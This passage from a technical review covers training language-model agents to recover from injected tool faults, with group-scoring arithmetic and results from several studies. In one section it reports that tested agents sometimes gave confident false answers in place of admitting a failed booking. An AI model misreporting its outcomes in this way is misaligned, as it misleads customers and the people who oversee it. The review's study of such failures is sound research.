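R_i is the attempt's reward, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training reinforces the choices in attempts with positive scores and discourages those in attempts with negative scores. If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt scores about 2.6 and each failed attempt scores about −0.4.

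If the agent recovers with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Chance of recovery, p | Mixed groups | Average attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 104 |
| 0 | 0% | no mixed groups |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 16 attempts per group and p = 0.01, 15% of groups are mixed, but each group takes twice as many attempts as a group of 8. The trainer can discard uniform groups, but only after running all their attempts.

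Scoring faulty and fault-free attempts together can also discourage recovery. Chen and colleagues put eight of each in the same group. Under a pass-or-fail reward, if all the fault-free attempts succeed and all the faulty ones fail, their scores are +1 and −1 respectively. Training then discourages everything the agent did after the faults, including sensible efforts to recover, and has no successful recovery to reinforce. To teach recovery, a group needs to include both successes and failures among its faulty attempts.

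### How the best timing depends on the agent

The repair model from the theory of early and late faults shows how timing affects this signal. With the same 5% risk of permanent damage as before, and r as the chance of repair at each step, it gives:

| | Recovers, 18 steps left | Mixed groups | Recovers, 2 steps left | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, r = 0.03 | 29% | 94% | 6% | 38% |
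| Stronger agent, r = 0.2 | 83% | 78% | 35% | 97% |

The late fault leaves the weak agent too few steps to recover, so most groups fail completely. The stronger agent gets more mixed groups from the late fault because it handles the early one so often. The numbers are invented, but they suggest starting with early faults and moving to later ones as the agent improves, which is the opposite of a reverse curriculum's order.

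### Four ways to keep faults recoverable

To check that each task still has a solution, Chen and colleagues list the tools that can complete it and which of them can replace one another. In runs meant to teach the agent to switch tools, they block only one of two equivalent tools. For example, the agent might be unable to look up a product by its number but still able to search by name.

A list made before the run can't show whether a solution remains after the agent has acted. If the booking agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, a working flight search won't help. A stronger check would start from the state just after the fault and execute a known solution. Even then, the agent might never find that solution.

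**Reserving steps.** If the agent needs three more steps to finish the booking and two to repair the fault, the trainer can inject the fault only when at least five steps remain. This rules out faults near the end of the trajectory unless the trainer raises the step limit, and an agent trained with a generous limit may come to depend on the extra steps.

Zhu and colleagues found such a dependence after ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks in which it could submit code, see the test results and revise. With a quarter of the usual turns, the trained model solved 31.5% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 42.8% for the original model. With all the turns, the trained model solved 66.5%, compared with 56.8% for the original.

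The remedy, BudgetMix, draws a turn limit for each group, between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, and tells the agent the limit. This raised the result at a quarter of the full limit to 45.5% without lowering the result at the full limit. A trainer could vary the number of steps left after a fault in the same way, although the shortest limits would make some tasks impossible.

**Capping severity.** Chen and colleagues allow at most two random faults per run in the first phases of training, and five after that. But limiting the number of faults doesn't limit how much damage they do. Five timeouts on a hotel search may do no harm, while a single false price just before payment can ruin the booking.

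A cap on consecutive faults can also conflict with the reward. After two consecutive random faults, a third call to the same tool always gets past the random injector. But the reward in this experiment is halved if the agent makes the same call three times, and falls to zero at four. An agent that correctly retries twice therefore earns half as much as one that avoids the repetition. The penalty is meant to discourage looping, a common failure in such training. Without a separate constraint that kept the agent close to its original behaviour, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with repetition rates above 80%.

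**Rewarding regret.** Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a different reward for the adversary in a method called PAIRED. The adversary earns the *regret*, which is the gap between a capable agent's score and the learner's. A fault that defeats both agents earns nothing, and neither does one that both handle easily. For four invented faults in the booking task:

| Fault | Learner succeeds | Capable agent succeeds | Regret | Learner's mixed groups |
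|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment never works | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| One lookup times out | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 15% |
| False fare, easy to check | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 94% |
| False fare, hard to check | 0% | 90% | 0.90 | 0% |

An adversary that minimised the learner's success would score the first and last faults equally. A regret-based adversary would avoid the first but select the last, which is recoverable in principle but gives this learner no successful attempts to reinforce. PAIRED trains the capable agent alongside the learner, which can keep their abilities closer together. However, the two may then share a weakness, and if neither has learned to handle a recoverable fault, the regret for that fault is zero.

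Regret therefore works best when combined with a minimum success rate for the agent, such as the 10% that Florensa and colleagues used to select starting points. The trainer has to keep measuring the agent's success rate as it learns, which takes further runs.

### Faults that leave no way forward

Removing every unrecoverable fault would leave a gap in the training, because real agents sometimes meet problems they can't solve. An agent that always found a solution during training would have little reason to learn to stop. If the payment service is down, for example, the booking agent should tell the customer that it hasn't booked the flight. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested sometimes gave a confident false answer instead of reporting a failure.

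For reinforcement learning, the answer is to change what counts as success. If an honest report earns a reward when no solution exists, an unrecoverable fault can produce mixed groups. The size of the reward matters, however. Suppose a quarter of runs are unrecoverable and the agent currently recovers in 20% of the others. With full credit for stopping, the average rewards are:

- 0.25 for giving up at the first error in every run
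- 0.15 for always persisting
- 0.40 for trying the alternatives and then reporting failure if none works

The third behaviour is best, but training can reinforce it only after the agent discovers it. Until then, training favours giving up. If stopping receives half credit, giving up earns only 0.125, so persisting is better. The trainer could also reward a report only if the agent had first tried the available alternatives.

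Chen and colleagues did not reward agents for stopping because they feared this would encourage them to stop too early. They still made up to a quarter of runs unsolvable in the last phase of training, and instructed the agent to hand over to a person once it had exhausted its options. Handovers rose from 23.7% of runs before the agent met unsolvable tasks to 33.3% in later phases. This increase doesn't show that the agent stopped in the right runs, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the reward taught it to stop.

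A reward for honest reporting also needs a reliable grader. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort the same runs by type of behaviour, and the models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. Kappa rose to 0.91 when the models compared the agent's answer with the known correct one. A trainer should therefore base the reward on the true state of the booking where possible.

### What ordinary training already achieves

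Agents make mistakes during ordinary reinforcement learning too, so they can learn some recovery without injected faults. Zhu and colleagues measured this with 191 partial runs from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Each run contained a failed tool call, and the model chose the next action in every run both before and after training. It corrected the call in 27.2% of cases before training and 41.4% after. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 5 to 24 percentage points.

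They also had Qwen3-4B continue from states they had deliberately made worse. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid, they made a move that took the agent further from the goal. In the programming tasks, a smaller model edited the code so that it passed fewer tests.

| | Original model | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, success from a worsened state | 38.6% | 51.3% |
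| Programming, success from a worsened state | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The training did not improve every decision. In the worsened states, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in programming, but in an even mixture of states from both models' runs, these figures were only 42.8% and 46.8%. Its advantage also appeared mainly later in a run, perhaps because an agent has more of its own mistakes to deal with by then.

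Training with injected faults therefore has to improve recovery more than the same amount of ordinary training does. The 41.4% figure measures correction of the agent's own failed calls, so it is not a direct target for every experiment. For example, a model that learns to remove an invalid argument may still accept a false fare.

### Training on written recoveries

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate recoveries. They cut off runs at the first error and had GPT-5 write what the agent should do next. The dataset has about 50,000 trajectories, 80% of which contain failures. Steps that correct an error get extra weight during training. In some examples the agent stops, such as by reporting that it lacks permission instead of retrying. Imitation can teach this without mixed groups because each example contains the desired response.

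When an error occurs in use, the system also looks up the most similar case in a collection of more than 55 failures and applies the recovery listed there. The next table separates the effect of training from the effect of this lookup. It shows the share of failures from which each agent recovered:

| Model | Original | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN with lookup |
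|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Three models did far better when trained on recoveries than when trained on successful runs. Llama-3.1-8B did no better with recoveries until the lookup supplied the answer.

The grading probably favours PALADIN. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools during testing and graded the agents against a guide to the expected recovery strategies. An agent that had learned GPT-5's style of recovery could score well without recovering as well with real tools. Vuddanti and colleagues report results for errors absent from the lookup collection, but those recovery rates match the main results to one decimal place for all four models, so they are weak evidence that the skill carries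 over to new errors.

Vuddanti and colleagues' injector could place errors at different steps and combine several in one run, but in their tests it injected one error at a specified turn. They compare models and methods, but do not compare early errors with late ones.

### Reinforcement learning with injected faults

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on 937 retail customer-service tasks, then tested it on 402 others. Each training run belonged to one of three scenarios: the original tool could still work, the agent had to switch to another tool, or no solution remained. Training began with the first scenario and gradually added the others.

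During training, the prompt also contained a "memory" that told the agent how often earlier runs had recovered from each error, which tools could replace one another, and when to retry or ask for help. The agent could have this text during testing too. The share of test tasks completed was:

| | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra tools available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
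| Training only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Memory only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training improved recovery by 6 to 7 points without harming performance on fault-free tasks, but adding the memory to the untrained model helped more. Once the agent had the memory, training added 3.9 points with the standard tools and 1.9 with the extra ones. The 1.9-point gain is smaller than the usual variation between test runs. Each model was trained only once, so another training run could give different results.

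The benefit of training depended on the type of fault. Compared with using the memory alone, adding training raised success by 10.5 points when a tool returned wrong facts, but by only 1.0 point when its response was unreadable. Without the memory, training on retail tasks raised success under faults by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on BFCL, so little of the benefit carried over to other tasks.

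The simulator also makes some faults easier to recover from than they are in practice. An explicit error always means the call did not take effect, so an agent trained only in this environment might learn to retry a payment after a timeout without checking whether the first payment went through.

Chen and colleagues also tried GRPO without the memory. On the full set of tasks, the success rate with faults was 23.0%, compared with 23.2% for the original model. But success without faults didn't improve either, so this is a poor test of how effective ordinary training would affect recovery. We still don't know how much of the 6-point gain required injected faults.

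*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a similar method, which mixes clean and faulty runs and changes the complexity of the faults as training proceeds. Under faulty conditions, the trained agent used 11.4 tool calls per task instead of 13.9, apparently because it had learned to make fewer redundant calls. Its output more than doubled, however, from 2,014 to 4,248 tokens.

### Training on the agent's own failures

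Another approach uses the agent's own mistakes. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) takes a run with a failed tool call, adds a simulated explanation of the error, and has the current agent try several times to recover. On BFCL, this raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. The agent practices recovery wherever it makes an error, so the timing of that practice changes as the agent improves.

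*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) creates new tasks instead of continuing the failed ones. One language model looks for patterns in the agent's failures, and another writes tasks that exercise those weaknesses. If the agent often picks the wrong version of a product, the new tasks might contain several similar products.

To keep the tasks solvable, SENTINEL starts with a sequence of tool calls that works in the environment, then writes a customer request to match it. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the trainer discards the group of attempts if all eight fail or all eight succeed, because the current agent cannot learn from them.

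Wang and colleagues tested the method on retail tasks, starting from Qwen3-4B and from a version that had already learned from example runs:

| Further training | Original model | Model trained on examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| General tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 78.1% |

General training made the stronger model worse, while SENTINEL improved it. The results cover one domain and are reported without margins of error, but they support matching practice to the agent's current weaknesses. Early in training, the agent often left out a required action. Later, it more often knew the right action but failed to ask for the customer's confirmation first. A fixed set of faults chosen at the start might have kept testing the first weakness after the agent had overcome it.

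SENTINEL shows the value of choosing tasks well, but it gives no evidence about early or late faults, because it injects no tool faults and Wang and colleagues classify the agent's failures by type rather than by step.

### No experiment varies only the timing

| Study | When faults or errors occurred in training |
|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | At the first error in each recorded run |
| Chen and colleagues | At random tool calls until the cap, or throughout the run for a blocked tool |
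| *Learning to Act under Noise* | In some runs, with a schedule that changed complexity |
| *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* | Wherever the agent's own calls failed |
| Wang and colleagues | No injected faults, only the agent's own mistakes |
| Zhu and colleagues | No injected faults, only the agent's own mistakes |

None of these studies trained otherwise identical agents with the same faults injected at different steps. No other published experiment appears to have done so for language-model agents. The evidence shows that practising recovery can help, but not whether agents learn more from late faults than from early ones.

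Such an experiment would have to control for more than the number of faults. In the repair model, 1,000 groups with an early fault give the weak agent about 940 mixed groups, while 1,000 with a late fault give it about 380. If the agent learned less from the late faults, this might be because fewer groups gave it any signal. One comparison should therefore use the same number of runs for both timings, to show which makes better use of computing time. Another should use the same number of mixed groups, counting only faulty attempts, to show whether the agent learns more from a successful recovery late in a run than from one near the start.
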